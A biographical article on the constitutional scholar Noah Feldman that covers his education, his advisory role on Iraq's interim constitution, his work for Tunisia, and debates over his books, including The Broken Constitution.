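# Noah Feldman: a career in constitutional law, from Iraq to the governance of AI companies

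## Education, clerkships and first book, to early 2003

Noah Feldman (born 1970) is an American scholar of constitutional law who has advised on constitution-making in Iraq and Tunisia and on the governance of technology companies, including Facebook and the AI developer Anthropic. As of December 2026, he is the Arthur Kingsley Porter University Professor at Harvard, a post he has held since October 2025. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard appoints four University Professors* (2025), University Professor is Harvard's highest faculty distinction and allows the holder to do research in any of the university's schools.

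Much of this advisory work is constitutional design, which means deciding which bodies hold power, who chooses their members, what limits them and how the rules can change. A country writing a constitution must settle, for example, whether a court may overrule the president and who appoints the judges. In a 2025 interview, The 92 Report's *Noah Feldman, American Legal Scholar, Academic, and Author*, Feldman applied the term to his work for Tunisia's constituent assembly. He then described Facebook's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, as "a version of constitutional design, but for a private company". He came to the subject through languages, medieval philosophy and American law.

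### Languages and the Oxford thesis

Feldman grew up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a Modern Orthodox Jewish home, which kept traditional Jewish law while taking part in secular education and work. He began learning Hebrew with a tutor at four. According to *Constitutional scholar Noah Feldman profiled by Lincoln Caplan*, he got the idea of learning Arabic on a trip to Israel at thirteen, when he saw signs in Hebrew and Arabic and thought that someone who knew both could help solve problems between Arabs and Israelis. Two years later he began studying Arabic under Wilson Bishai at Harvard's summer school. He learned Aramaic by studying the Talmud, the central compilation of rabbinic law and argument. He learned French at school and later taught himself to read Latin and Greek.

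Feldman concentrated in Near Eastern languages and civilizations at Harvard College and graduated first in his class in 1992. His teachers in medieval Jewish and Islamic studies included Isadore Twersky, Bernard Septimus and Muhsin Mahdi. He also took three or four courses with the political philosopher Robert Nozick and one in constitutional law with H. W. Perry.

Feldman next went to Oxford on a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for students from abroad to study there. He finished his D.Phil., Oxford's doctorate, in 1994, in two years instead of the usual three. Accounts of its subject differ. Caplan gives Islamic political thought, while Harvard Law School's faculty page, *Noah Feldman*, gives Aristotle's *Ethics* and its Islamic reception. Feldman told The 92 Report that his doctorate was in medieval Islamic and Jewish studies. A Times Higher Education review of his first book, *Answer lies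 in debate among equals*, credited him with a doctorate in Islamic jurisprudence.

Feldman's thesis, *Reading the Nicomachean ethics with Ibn Rushd* (1994), runs to 309 leaves. The *Nicomachean Ethics* is Aristotle's treatise on the good human life and the character traits a person needs to live it. Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), known in Latin as Averroes, was a judge and philosopher in Muslim Spain who wrote commentaries on most of Aristotle's works. His commentary on the *Ethics* is a *talkhīṣ*, or "middle commentary". Scholars long treated middle commentaries as a single type, broadly a paraphrase of Aristotle's text, but *Averroes' Middle Commentary on Book I of the Nicomachean Ethics* (2014) argues that they vary in form and style. Most of the Arabic original of the *Ethics* commentary is lost, and the work survives chiefly in medieval Hebrew and Latin translations, so it suited someone with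 Feldman's languages.

"Political thought" is a fair description of the thesis, because Aristotle regarded ethics as part of the study of politics and ends the *Ethics* by asking what laws would help to make citizens good. "Jurisprudence" is misleading, since the thesis concerned a work of philosophy.

### Yale and the two clerkships

Feldman applied to law school because he wanted training as a problem-solver, Caplan reports. At Yale he became a protégé of Owen Fiss, a scholar of constitutional law and civil procedure, and worked on the Middle East Legal Studies Seminar, which Fiss had founded with the school's dean, Anthony Kronman. The seminar brings Yale faculty and students together with judges, practitioners and legal academics from across the Middle East to discuss topics including the prospects for democracy there. It combined two interests that Feldman had pursued in separate degrees.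 He stayed involved after graduating in 1997 and was its co-convener by 2003, according to the biography attached to his *Testimony of Noah Feldman* (2003), a statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

Feldman then spent 1997–98 as a law clerk to Harry Edwards, chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many challenges to government agencies' decisions. He clerked for Justice David Souter of the Supreme Court in the 1998–99 term. A law clerk in the United States is usually a recent graduate who spends a year assisting one judge. The clerk reads the parties' arguments, researches the law, writes "bench memos" that prepare the judge for a hearing and often drafts parts of the judge's opinions.

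Souter left his clerks less to write than most judges do. In *In Memoriam* (2025), a set of tributes to Souter, former clerk Kevin Newsom recalls that bench memos were limited to two single-spaced pages. Heather Gerken, another former clerk, adds that Souter read the memo only after reading every brief and relevant case himself, and that he drafted his own opinions. When a prisoner on death row petitioned for a last-minute stay, a clerk from each justice's chambers typically stayed late into the night until the case ended, nearly always with an execution.

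What Feldman valued was the conversation. The day after Souter died, Feldman, in *David Souter Set an Example for the Supreme Court* (2025), wrote of exchanging ideas and stories in the justice's office and of feeling himself part of "a chain of transmission" that reached back to the Puritans. His contribution to *In Memoriam* sets out the ideas he thought Souter had passed on:

1. The Constitution protects values as well as laying down rules, and it does not spell all of them out.
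2. Those values conflict. Here Feldman hears the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that goods such as liberty and equality cannot all be fully realised together. This is value pluralism.
3. Judges who interpret the Constitution therefore have to choose between values, whether they admit it or not.
4. To keep the choice from being arbitrary, they should look to the country's traditions, understood as living and capable of growth. Souter took this from an earlier justice, John Marshall Harlan II.

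Feldman's example is *Hurley* (1995). Massachusetts courts had required the organisers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a group expressing Irish-American gay pride. Souter, writing for the Supreme Court, weighed equality against free speech and decided for speech, reasoning that American tradition protects a speaker in the street from state interference with the content of the message.

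Originalists, who hold that judges should keep to the Constitution's historical meaning, doubt that a "living tradition" restrains anyone. Feldman's own example partly supports them. He concedes that the right of assembly Souter traced to "ancient times" was probably not ancient in a strict historical sense, and a judge who may decide how to describe a tradition has a good deal of freedom to decide what it requires. Feldman answers that this freedom is part of judging, and that Souter used it cautiously. He had made a similar case when Souter retired in 2009, in *Striving always to get it right*, a set of reflections by Feldman, Jeannie Suk and two others. There he called Souter a Burkean conservative, after the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, who believed that slow change preserves what is worth keeping. On this view, the purpose of preserving settled norms is to expand liberty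 gradually.

Feldman wrote these tributes as an admirer, ten and twenty-six years after the clerkship, so they are weak evidence of what he thought in 1999, but they fit his later work. In 2020 he told Caplan that constitutionalism is a social practice through which citizens manage political life and its conflicting values. This is close to Souter's position, except that Souter gave judges the role Feldman gives citizens.

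### The Society of Fellows and New York University

After clerking for Justice Souter, Feldman returned to Harvard as a junior fellow of its Society of Fellows, which he now chairs. The Society gives young scholars three years to study whatever they like, with no formal requirements. The Harvard Gazette dates his fellowship to 1998–2001, but that would overlap with the clerkship. His 2003 Senate biography and his speaker page at the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, both give 1999–2002, which fits. He researched the relationship between religion and state in Islam and in the United States, and one of his projects became his first book.

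In the autumn of 2001, on leave from the fellowship, he began teaching administrative law at New York University, commuting from Cambridge. On September 11 he was on a flight from Boston to New York when two other planes hit the World Trade Center. Scholars had discussed whether Islam and democracy were compatible in seminars like the one at Yale, but the question soon became a matter of American foreign policy.

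### *After Jihad*

Feldman's *After Jihad* came out in April 2003, while the United States was at war in Iraq. He was writing against the view, summarized in the Christian Science Monitor's *Islam and democracy*, that Islam teaches submission to God and to rulers alike, and so leaves Muslims unfit to take part in electoral politics or respect minority rights.

Feldman began *After Jihad* with Algeria, where the government kept an Islamic party from power before the party's commitment to democracy could be tested. The ruling party, the FLN, allowed competitive elections after protests in the late 1980s. A new Islamic party, the FIS, won 62 percent of the vote in the local elections of June 1990, and in the first round of the national elections of December 1991 it took 188 of 429 seats to the FLN's 15. At the generals' insistence, the government then cancelled the second round, banned the FIS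 and jailed its leaders. France and the United States went along. Edward Djerejian, an assistant secretary of state, said Washington opposed "one person, one vote, one time", meaning elections whose winners would hold no more of them. The civil war that followed killed at least 100,000 people.

Feldman argued that Islam and democracy are compatible, starting from the notion that both are "mobile ideas", which Yee's review, *After Jihad* (2003), describes as simple, universal and flexible. Each has spread through very different societies and changed along the way, so he thought it useful to ask what people can make of them in combination, and saw little sense in comparing them as fixed doctrines to find a clash. In a talk that February, *Politics and religion are technologies* (2003), he treated politics and religion as tools for connecting and managing groups of people. He also argued that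 Islam and democracy both rest on human equality, as Publishers Weekly's *After Jihad* reports.

In a democracy the people are sovereign, while for a believing Muslim God is. Feldman devoted a chapter to this problem, which would be hard to resolve if democracy required a secular state, but he denied that it does. The Forward's *Separation of Mosque and State* cites his observation that most European democracies do not guarantee the separation of church and state, and that some keep an official religion. In Senate testimony that September, he said that a constitution may name Islam as the state's religion so long as it effectively guarantees liberty and equality to everyone, regardless of religion or sex.

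Feldman attributed the region's dictatorships not to Islam but partly to oil and partly to Western support for the men in charge. A government that lives on oil revenue, he argued, can pay off some of its critics and suppress the rest. He advised the United States to side with Islamic democrats. Backing autocrats who had lost their citizens' confidence fed anti-Americanism, which he considered more dangerous in the long run than the risk of fundamentalists winning an election. He argued that siding with Islamic democrats would hold them to the principles they professed, and that it would also be right because it agreed with what Americans said they believed.

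Kramer, in *Noah Feldman*, complained that the book's idea was old, and that John Esposito of Georgetown University had presented Islamists as the best hope for Middle Eastern democracy a decade earlier. The Forward's reviewer, who admired the book, thought its optimism might be justified for the United States but not for Israel, because elected Islamic governments would reflect popular hostility to a Jewish state.

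Jonathan Tepperman raised a deeper objection in The New York Times, where he located the book's main problem in Feldman's "presumption that moderation will ultimately prevail". Feldman was comparing two risks, and the comparison favours elections only if Islamic parties, once in office, will probably respect minorities and leave when they lose. Otherwise the West will have helped bring to power the governments Djerejian feared. Algeria could not settle the question, because the army stepped in before the FIS had governed. Feldman relied instead on his reading of Muslim opinion. He believed that violent jihad had lost most of its popular support and that the attacks of September 11 were its "last, desperate gasp". The rise of the Islamic State a decade later is evidence against the forecast, but it does not refute the claim about opinion, because a militant group can seize territory without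 majority support. In 2020, Caplan called Tepperman's doubt prophetic.

The Middle East Quarterly's review, *After Jihad* (2004), was harsher and found a simplistic "why not?" attitude throughout the book. It also suggested that this optimism may have won Feldman his next job, as an adviser on Iraq's constitution. Feldman had written that Iraq after Saddam Hussein would inevitably become "a laboratory for trying out the mobile idea of democracy".

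## Advising on Iraq's interim constitution, and what he concluded from it

Feldman was senior constitutional adviser to the US-led administration of occupied Iraq from April to July 2003. He was 32 and in his second year of teaching at New York University. He served first under Jay Garner, a retired general who ran the Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance after Baghdad fell on April 9, and then under L. Paul Bremer, a former American diplomat who replaced Garner within weeks. The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), which grew out of Garner's office, governed Iraq from spring 2003 to June 2004.

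The Bush administration wanted a constitutional lawyer who spoke Arabic, according to the introduction to Feldman's January 2005 Carnegie Council talk, *What We Owe Iraq*. Feldman attributed his selection to "a very idiosyncratic skill set". He told the audience he was not a neoconservative (someone who supports spreading democracy through American power).

Feldman spent about five weeks of the appointment in Baghdad. On April 28 he watched Garner tell about 300 prominent Iraqis that they were in charge of their own government. At the time, Iraq had no government, and looters had gutted the ministries. Feldman and a few colleagues wrote to Washington that nobody was running the country.

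### Who wrote the interim constitution

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) planned for a selected body of Iraqis to write a permanent constitution, with a referendum and elections to follow. Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the leading cleric of Iraq's Shi'i majority, objected in a fatwa, or legal opinion, on June 26, 2003. He ruled that the occupying forces had no authority to appoint the drafters and that Iraqis must elect them. In *The Democratic Fatwa* (2005), Feldman called the fatwa "pure democratic theory" because Sistani cited no Islamic legal texts.

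In September 2003, Feldman told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) was right to be wary of a national election, because Iraq lacked voter rolls, a recent census and fair districts. He thought a referendum on a slate of drafters might be enough. The slate would come from the Iraqi Governing Council, a body of 25 Iraqis that the CPA had set up in July. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani held out for elections, and in November the CPA gave way. In *Constitutional Politics and Text in the New Iraq* (2006), Feldman and Roman Martinez, a former political adviser at the CPA, called the long search for an alternative to elections a mistake.

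Under the new plan, the Governing Council would write an interim constitution by March 2004 and an elected assembly would write the permanent one. The Council called its text the Transitional Administrative Law (TAL), to avoid breaching the fatwa. By then Feldman had left the government payroll. A Daily Telegraph report carried by Gulf News (2003) described him as an unpaid adviser to the CPA, the White House and several factions on the Council. From November 2003 to March 2004 he advised members of the TAL's drafting committee, also without pay.

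Adnan Pachachi, a former foreign minister, chaired the committee. His draft and a rival Kurdish one both failed. Bremer then negotiated language on federalism with the Kurdish leaders. Meanwhile, Pachachi's aide Feisal al-Istrabadi worked with another council member's deputy and some CPA officials to write a new draft on less contentious matters, such as the judiciary. The Council bargained over the remaining disputes in the last two weeks of February and signed the TAL on March 8.

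Some accounts, such as The World's *The seeds of Iraq's failed democracy were sown early on* (2014), say Feldman "helped to draft" the interim constitution, which is accurate only in a loose sense. When Feldman and Martinez name the people behind the main drafts, they do not include him, although a co-author may have reasons to leave himself out. In his Carnegie talk, Feldman said the interim constitution had taken most of his energy for the better part of a year. He was "kind of proud" of its clause against laws that contradict either Islam or democracy, but did not claim to have written it.

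Feldman had no direct part in writing the permanent constitution, according to *Scholarship in “Plain English”* (Tecimer, 2017), a summary of his 2005 article "Imposed Constitutionalism". The newspaper *al-Zaman* alleged that he had written a CPA report on the constitution's likely form. Feldman denied this in an email to the blog Informed Comment, which concluded that the newspaper had mistaken his remarks to the Telegraph for a position paper (*Feldman Denies Writing Report*, 2003).

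### The TAL's main choices

Iraqis approved a permanent constitution in October 2005. It kept much of the TAL, with changes that mostly favoured the Shi'i Islamist parties.

| Subject | TAL (2004) | Constitution (2005) |
|---|---|---|
| Islam in legislation | Official religion and "a source" of legislation | Official religion and "a fundamental source" |
| Forbidden laws | Laws contradicting agreed provisions of Islam, democratic principles or basic rights | The same three bans, with stronger wording on Islam |
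| Religious freedom | A right of each individual | Kept |
| Women in the assembly | A goal of at least a quarter of seats | Kept |
| Human rights treaties | Iraqis hold the rights in treaties Iraq has joined | A general duty to respect international obligations |
| Federalism | Kurdish self-government in the north | Kept, and other provinces may form regions with similar powers |
| Presidency | Three members, who must agree unanimously | Kept for one term, then a single ceremonial president |
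| Three-province veto | Applies to the permanent constitution | Applies to the first round of amendments |

The Islamists wanted Islam to be "the source" of legislation, which would have cast doubt on any statute without a basis in Islamic law. They accepted "a source" in exchange for a ban on laws that contradict Islam. Kurds and secular Arabs obtained bans on laws that contradict democracy or basic rights. The three bans can conflict, for instance over a statute giving sons and daughters equal inheritances, and neither the interim constitution nor the permanent one of 2005 ranks them. A supreme court would have to decide which prevails, so in 2005 the parties fought over its membership. They agreed to include experts in Islamic jurisprudence but left the number to a later law, which would need a two-thirds majority to pass.

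The Islamists had grown stronger by then, because a Shi'i coalition had won more than half the seats in the assembly elected in January 2005. Feldman and Martinez summarize the trend as "more democracy meant more Islam". One result was that the new constitution let Iraqis follow the rules of their own religion or sect on marriage, divorce and inheritance, which a single national code had governed since 1959. Feldman and Martinez saw a danger that women would "choose" religious law under intimidation.

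Federalism caused more conflict than religion did. The Kurds had governed themselves in the north since the early 1990s, and they kept that autonomy under the interim constitution, while Baghdad controlled defence, foreign policy, money and oil. In August 2005 a Shi'i leader called for a nine-province region in the south. Sunni Arabs feared that the oil would go to the Kurdish and Shi'i regions and leave the centre with nothing.

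The Council added the three-province veto at the last minute. The permanent constitution would fail if two-thirds of the voters in any three provinces rejected it, however large the national majority in favour. The rule protected the Kurds, who governed three provinces. Sistani objected to giving a minority this power, and at his urging the UN Security Council left the TAL out of its resolution recognizing the new Iraqi government.

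Sunni Arabs came close to using the veto. More than 78 percent of voters nationwide approved the constitution, but over 96 percent in Anbar and over 81 percent in Salah ad-Din rejected it. Another 83,283 votes against it in a third province, Ninewa, would have defeated it.

### The argument of *What We Owe Iraq*

Feldman published *What We Owe Iraq* in 2004 and set out its reasoning in the Carnegie talk. He argued that anyone who believes people should govern themselves, including an occupation's own officials, must regard an unelected occupation government as in some way illegitimate. Only the aim of self-government could justify it, and only if self-government was achievable and the people wanted it. Feldman thought both conditions held in Iraq in 2003. He estimated that roughly 80 percent of Iraqis, mainly Shi'is and Kurds, wanted democracy.

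An occupier's first duty is to keep people safe. The Hague Regulations, a set of treaty rules on war and occupation, require it to preserve "public life and order". Feldman held that the duty would exist even without the treaty, because Iraqis had not asked the United States to topple their government and most people would prefer even a genocidal government to anarchy. He took "public life" to mean independent institutions run by Iraqis. Such institutions also depend on security, because nobody can campaign or hold a party meeting under attack.

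Under the traditional reading of international law, an occupier should leave a country's laws alone except where they violate basic human rights. The Coalition Provisional Authority instead enacted nearly a hundred laws, on matters from bankruptcy to the tribunal that would try Saddam Hussein. Feldman observed that the United States was changing international law by acting on its own interpretation of it.

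Feldman argued that elections matter at this stage because they identify who can bargain for each community. The United States and the United Nations had chosen the negotiators of the interim constitution. Sunnis from Saddam's Ba'th Party would not work with them and so had no representative in the negotiations, which Feldman considered one reason the insurgency grew. He concluded that the Americans should stay until an elected government could keep order, but should leave if that government told them to.

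Feldman lowered his standard for success. In September 2003 he told senators that the United States was responsible for leaving Iraqis better off than it had found them. By January 2005 he was asking that they at least not end up worse off than if the Americans had never come.

A reviewer for the Middle East Forum, an American think tank, complained that Feldman assumes a duty to create "a legitimate democratic state" without arguing for it. The talk contains a partial answer. Destroying a government without its people's consent is a good reason to restore order, but a weaker reason to build a democracy. The traditional law of occupation counts against building one, since it limits how far an occupier may change institutions.

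### Legitimacy and local knowledge

A protester once told Feldman that Americans shouldn't write Iraq's constitution, and he agreed. In "Imposed Constitutionalism" he contrasted Iraq with postwar Japan and Germany, where he thought the United States had simply drafted the constitutions. In Iraq, outsiders applied pressure, but nearly everyone accepted that Iraqis should decide. He identified three American pressure groups: human rights advocates, who wanted international commitments in the text; neoconservatives, who wanted a secular state like Turkey's; and evangelical Christians, who opposed any official role for Islam.

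Feldman doubted that such pressure could achieve much. As Tecimer explains, he argued that constitutional rules last when local elites find it in their interest to follow them. He made the same case in *Imposed Constitutions and Established Religion* (2006), warning that equality could become a formality if it rested on demands from outsiders who would eventually leave.

Feldman and Martinez argue that some scholars overstate American influence, and cite the political theorist Andrew Arato's article "Interim Imposition" (2004) as an example. They reply that Iraqi exiles had already agreed on democracy, Islam, federalism and human rights in 1992, and that Iraqi views prevailed over American ones on religion. They add that a ban on laws contradicting Islam would have astonished the Bush administration before the war.

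This is good evidence that Iraqis shaped the text, though both writers had worked for the CPA. It does not show that the constitution was legitimate, because elite self-interest can explain why a constitution survives without showing that people consented to it. The referendum provided some consent, but most Sunni Arabs had boycotted the election that chose the assembly, and Shi'i and Kurdish leaders made the central deal largely without them. Feldman had said in January 2005 that a negotiation that does not match actual power is "a wasted negotiation", and that without an agreement with the Sunnis Iraq faced a protracted civil war. That August he publicly supported calls to extend the drafting deadline, while American officials urged the Iraqis to finish. Sectarian civil war followed in 2006. Qaddour (2022), in *Iraq's Constitutional Moments and the Institutionalization of Ethno-Sectarianism*,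 blames bargaining between ethnic and religious blocs for putting Iraq on an "undemocratic trajectory".

Edward Said, the Palestinian-American literary critic, objected to Feldman himself. In an article quoted in The Village Voice's *Have a Nice Country*, he wrote that Feldman had "never practiced law in the Arab world, never been to Iraq". He called the choice a snub to the many Arab and Muslim lawyers who could have done the job. Kramer (2005) wrote that Feldman fell out with the CPA and went home "in a huff". The break was probably not complete. The Telegraph reported that he went on advising the CPA, and *Caliphs and the Constitution*, in New York University's The Law School Magazine, reported that Council members kept seeking his advice.

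Feldman's forecasts are a fairer test of what he knew. In 2003 he correctly predicted that an elected Iraqi government would probably not be secular and that federalism would be the hardest constitutional issue. But he told the Senate that the political process was going surprisingly smoothly and that the radical cleric Muqtada al-Sadr looked like "a small-time annoyance". The following spring, Sadr's militia was seizing police stations. There is also some support for Said's point about practical experience. Mike Kelly, an Australian colonel who had worked on East Timor's constitutional process, warned in May 2003 that Iraqis would never accept a constitution drafted without a national vote first. Four months after that warning, Feldman was still advising against an election, though he later called Kelly "entirely right".

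Feldman told The 92 Report that his main lesson from Iraq was that a legal system cannot work until someone controls the territory. In the Carnegie talk, he blamed American naivety about democracy. He said officials were so anxious not to behave like imperialists that they put nobody in charge, and that they dissolved the Iraqi army for fear it might one day overthrow an elected government. He would have kept the army and put one person, an officer or a civilian, in charge of both the civilian and the military forces for a couple of years, undemocratically if necessary. He believed Iraqis would have accepted this because he saw no impatience for self-rule in the first two or three months. Sistani's fatwa, eleven weeks after the fall of Baghdad, suggests that their patience had limits, at least on the constitution.

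### Later books and Tunisia

In Iraq, a cleric with no public office had forced an occupying power to change its plans. *The Fall and Rise of the Islamic State* (2008) is about a time when religious scholars routinely had such influence. Feldman argues that for centuries Muslim rulers governed under the shari'a, a law they had not made. Scholars interpreted it, and a ruler needed their approval to be seen as legitimate, especially when the succession was in dispute. In the nineteenth century, Ottoman reformers turned much of the law into codes issued by the state, and the scholars lost control of it. An elected parliament might have replaced them as a check on the ruler, but the sultan suspended it in 1878, within two years of its creation.

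Carnegie Council's *The Fall and Rise of the Islamic State* (2008) describes the result as "unchecked executive dominance". Feldman argued that this makes Islamic politics attractive to voters who are tired of corrupt governments and associate the shari'a with the rule of law. He thought a modern Islamic state could be just only if new institutions restored the balance of power, and he did not propose simply to restore the scholars. Iraq and Afghanistan had made a start. In a passage reproduced in Patrick's *New Islamic Democracies* (2008), he called their constitutions both democratic and Islamic, "whatever their many flaws".

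The scholars' power was limited. They commanded no troops, and rulers appointed the judges, so the scholars could check rulers only while rulers needed their approval. A modern constitutional court has a similar weakness.

The Arab Spring, which began in December 2010, raised the question of self-government without an occupier. Feldman's *The Arab Winter* (2020) opens with the protesters' chant that the people want the overthrow of the regime. He notes that "the people" takes a singular verb in Arabic, as if they had become one. According to Caplan, Feldman refuses to call the Arab Spring a failure because Arabs, whose political lives had long been determined by conquerors, showed that they could make their own politics, even if only briefly. Feldman accepts that many people's lives became worse, and that "the current winter may last a generation or more".

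He had judged the United States in Iraq by a different standard, asking whether Iraqis would end up worse off. The difference is defensible because an occupier is responsible for what happens to people who did not ask for the occupation, whereas people who rise up choose the risk themselves. But the civil war in Syria also harmed Syrians who had never joined a protest, and the value of collective action does little to make up for what they suffered.

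Tunisia was the exception in *The Arab Winter*, a country that overthrew its dictator and became a constitutional democracy. Feldman travelled there five or six times to advise members of its Constituent Assembly, who this time had been elected, not chosen by an occupier. The assembly adopted a constitution in January 2014, and in 2025 he told The 92 Report that it had worked "pretty well for about a decade". That is generous, since President Kais Saied suspended parliament in July 2021, the year after the book appeared, and brought in a new constitution in 2022. Feldman acknowledges that much of Tunisia's democratic progress has been reversed, and he uses its Constitutional Court to illustrate how far constitutions depend on norms and conventions. The 2014 constitution provided for the court, but politicians never agreed on its members, so when Saied claimed emergency powers, there was no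 constitutional court to rule on whether he could keep them.

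## Harvard professor, author and columnist, 2005 to 2026

Feldman published his first book on the U.S. Constitution in the summer of 2005, while Iraqis were drafting their permanent constitution. New York University gave him tenure that year and the Cecelia Goetz chair in 2006. Harvard Law School hired him in 2007 as Bemis Professor of International Law. In 2014 he moved to a chair named after Felix Frankfurter, a Harvard professor whom Franklin Roosevelt appointed to the Supreme Court. He became chairman of the Society of Fellows in July 2020 and a University Professor in October 2025. Harvard Law School also lists him as founding director of the university's program on Jewish and Israeli law and as co-author, with Kathleen Sullivan, of a constitutional law casebook now in its 22nd edition.

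Little of his writing is conventional legal scholarship. He told Caplan that the best academic work is a conversation among a tiny number of specialists, and that he wanted to write books that added to scholarship but could also be read by other people. Most of his books are about either Islam and democracy or the history of the American Constitution. Two are on other subjects. In *Cool War* (2013), he argued that the United States and China were becoming strategic rivals while their economies still depended on each other. In *To Be a Jew Today* (2024), he grouped Jews by their beliefs about God, Israel and Jewish peoplehood instead of by denomination, and presented struggle with the tradition as something they share.

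### Church and state, Roosevelt's justices and Madison

The First Amendment forbids Congress to make any law "respecting an establishment of religion", and Americans have long disagreed about what that rules out. In *Divided by God* (2005), Feldman described a dispute between "values evangelicals", who want religious values to inform government, and "legal secularists", who want government kept clear of religion. He proposed a compromise in which governments could display religious symbols and officials could speak in religious terms, but no public money would go to religious institutions.

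Feldman based the distinction on history. He argued that the founding generation cared above all about liberty of conscience and thought that taxing people to support a church they did not belong to violated it. A nativity scene outside a town hall, by contrast, forces nobody to do anything. The usual objection, which Justice Sandra Day O'Connor had made part of the law in the 1980s, is that an official display can still signal to members of other faiths that they are outsiders.

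The Supreme Court has since moved closer to Feldman's position on religious symbols but further from his position on public funding of religion. In 2019 it allowed a forty-foot cross, a memorial to the dead of the First World War, to stay on public land in Maryland. In 2022 it ruled that Maine could not exclude religious schools from a program that pays private school tuition. Feldman's bargain only makes sense if both parts hold, and secularists have now lost on both symbols and funding.

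*Scorpions* (2010) is a group biography of four justices whom Roosevelt appointed, and its title comes from a remark that the Court is "nine scorpions in a bottle". Roosevelt wanted judges who would uphold his economic program, and all four began as his allies. They soon fell out over how to read the Constitution. As Caplan summarizes the book, each came to stand for a different judicial philosophy:

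- Felix Frankfurter believed in restraint. Judges should not strike down a reasonable law because they dislike its purpose.
- Hugo Black wanted the Court to enforce only the plain meaning of the Constitution's text, an early form of originalism.
- Robert Jackson was a pragmatist who thought the Court's job was to arbitrate between competing interests, such as those of a state and a citizen.
- William O. Douglas, a legal realist, regarded law as partly what powerful people do and partly the reasons they give for it, and saw little cause for a judge to hold back.

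Feldman traces these views to the men's backgrounds and rivalries. Frankfurter believed in deferring to legislatures, which was a liberal position when conservative judges were striking down labour laws but became a conservative one when the laws restricted speech or civil rights. He kept to it and ended up as the country's best-known judicial conservative.

In *The Three Lives of James Madison* (2017), Feldman applied the same method to one man. Madison first designed a national government to replace a loose confederation of states. He then founded a party with Thomas Jefferson to oppose Alexander Hamilton, whose reading of the Constitution Madison thought favoured financiers. In his third life he was secretary of state and then president. Feldman focuses on how Madison revised his ideas when they failed in practice, including his hope that a large republic would keep factions weak. Feldman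 was confident that the system could survive the factions of his own time too. He ended a 2017 TED talk on the book with "It's going to be okay", which Caplan, three years later, thought "stubbornly naïve".

On December 4, 2019, Feldman told the House Judiciary Committee that there were constitutional grounds to impeach President Trump. He was one of four law professors who testified on the question. Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to announce an investigation of Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election, while holding back military aid. The Constitution allows impeachment for "high crimes and misdemeanors", which Feldman took to include abusing office for personal advantage. TheBlaze's *Amy Coney Barrett receives endorsement from very unlikely source* quotes his testimony that Trump had committed such offences "by corruptly abusing the office of the presidency". Feldman also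 told the members that they might meet Madison and Hamilton in the afterlife and have to explain what they had done. Pamela Karlan and Michael Gerhardt agreed with him, but Jonathan Turley, whom the Republicans had called, thought the evidence too thin. The House impeached Trump two weeks later, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

### *The Broken Constitution*

*The Broken Constitution* (2021), Feldman's most disputed book on American history, argues that Abraham Lincoln broke the Constitution he said he was preserving and made a different one possible. The Constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of a state's slaves when allotting seats in Congress and required free states to return people who had escaped slavery. Feldman regards it as a practical bargain between slave and free states rather than a moral charter. Lincoln thought slavery was wrong but accepted the bargain for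 the sake of the Union.

In Feldman's account, Lincoln ended it with three decisions as president. He went to war to force the seceding states back, suspended habeas corpus (the right to have a court review one's detention) without waiting for Congress, and freed the slaves in the rebelling states. According to Harvard Law School's *Preserve, protect and defend*, Feldman considers the suspension among the most flagrant violations, because Lincoln's government used it to close scores of newspapers and hold thousands of political prisoners. In *Lincoln's Dictatorship*, an extract from the book, Feldman (2021) gives the reasoning that connects the three decisions: secession had broken the compact between the states, and "the breaking of the compact justified breaking the rules the compact contained." After the war, the Thirteenth, Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments abolished slavery and promised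 equality, which gave the country what Feldman calls a moral Constitution.

In *The Constitution at War With Itself* (2022), a reviewer for The Bulwark thought Feldman had made readers face a rupture that Americans usually overlook. Two leading historians of slavery and antislavery politics were hostile. Wilentz, in *New Book Says Jefferson Davis was Right About the Constitution*, complained that, apart from the morality of slavery, Feldman consistently preferred the slaveholders' legal arguments to Lincoln's. James Oakes made the fuller case in *Was Emancipation Constitutional?* (2022). He wrote that Feldman could present emancipation as a break only by leaving out decades of antislavery argument about the Constitution and playing down what Congress did in 1862, when it forbade the army to return fugitives, abolished slavery in Washington and banned it in the western territories. Coming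 after those measures, the Emancipation Proclamation of January 1863 looks like the climax of a policy already under way.

Feldman answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that accused Oakes of "whitewashing". He pointed to Lincoln's first inaugural address, in which the new president said he had no lawful right to interfere with slavery where it existed. He denied believing that the southern states had a right to secede, and he denied relying on Confederates. The book gives four pages to Benjamin Curtis, a former Supreme Court justice from Boston who wrote a pamphlet against the Proclamation. (The letter credits Curtis with a dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, decided 22 years after he died. Curtis dissented in *Dred Scott*.)

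Oakes replied that Lincoln's promise was about peacetime. In war, he argued, the federal government claimed powers over slavery that it otherwise lacked, and nearly every Founder who spoke on the subject accepted that an army could free an enemy's slaves. He also accused Feldman of misusing Lincoln's remark, in a September 1861 letter to Senator Orville Browning, that an order freeing rebels' slaves in Missouri was "simply 'dictatorship'". Oakes reads the remark as a rebuke to the general who issued the order. Feldman has the stronger case on this point, because Lincoln also denied in the letter that a general "or a President" could make permanent rules of property by proclamation.

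The Yale historian John Fabian Witt disagreed with both men. In *Emancipation and the Law of War*, Witt (2022) argued that Oakes had the Founders' position backwards. A government could free its own citizens' slaves in wartime without raising any issue under international law, but American statesmen insisted for eighty years that nobody could lawfully free an enemy's. The Declaration of Independence condemned Britain for encouraging slaves to rise up, and the treaty that ended the War of 1812 required the British to return those they had taken. John Quincy Adams spent more than a decade pursuing slaveholders' claims for compensation under it. Yet this was the self-serving position of a slave society, and European jurists did not share it. The code of war that Lincoln issued in 1863 brought the United States into line with their view. On Witt's account, Lincoln transformed the law rather than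 breaking it or complying with it.

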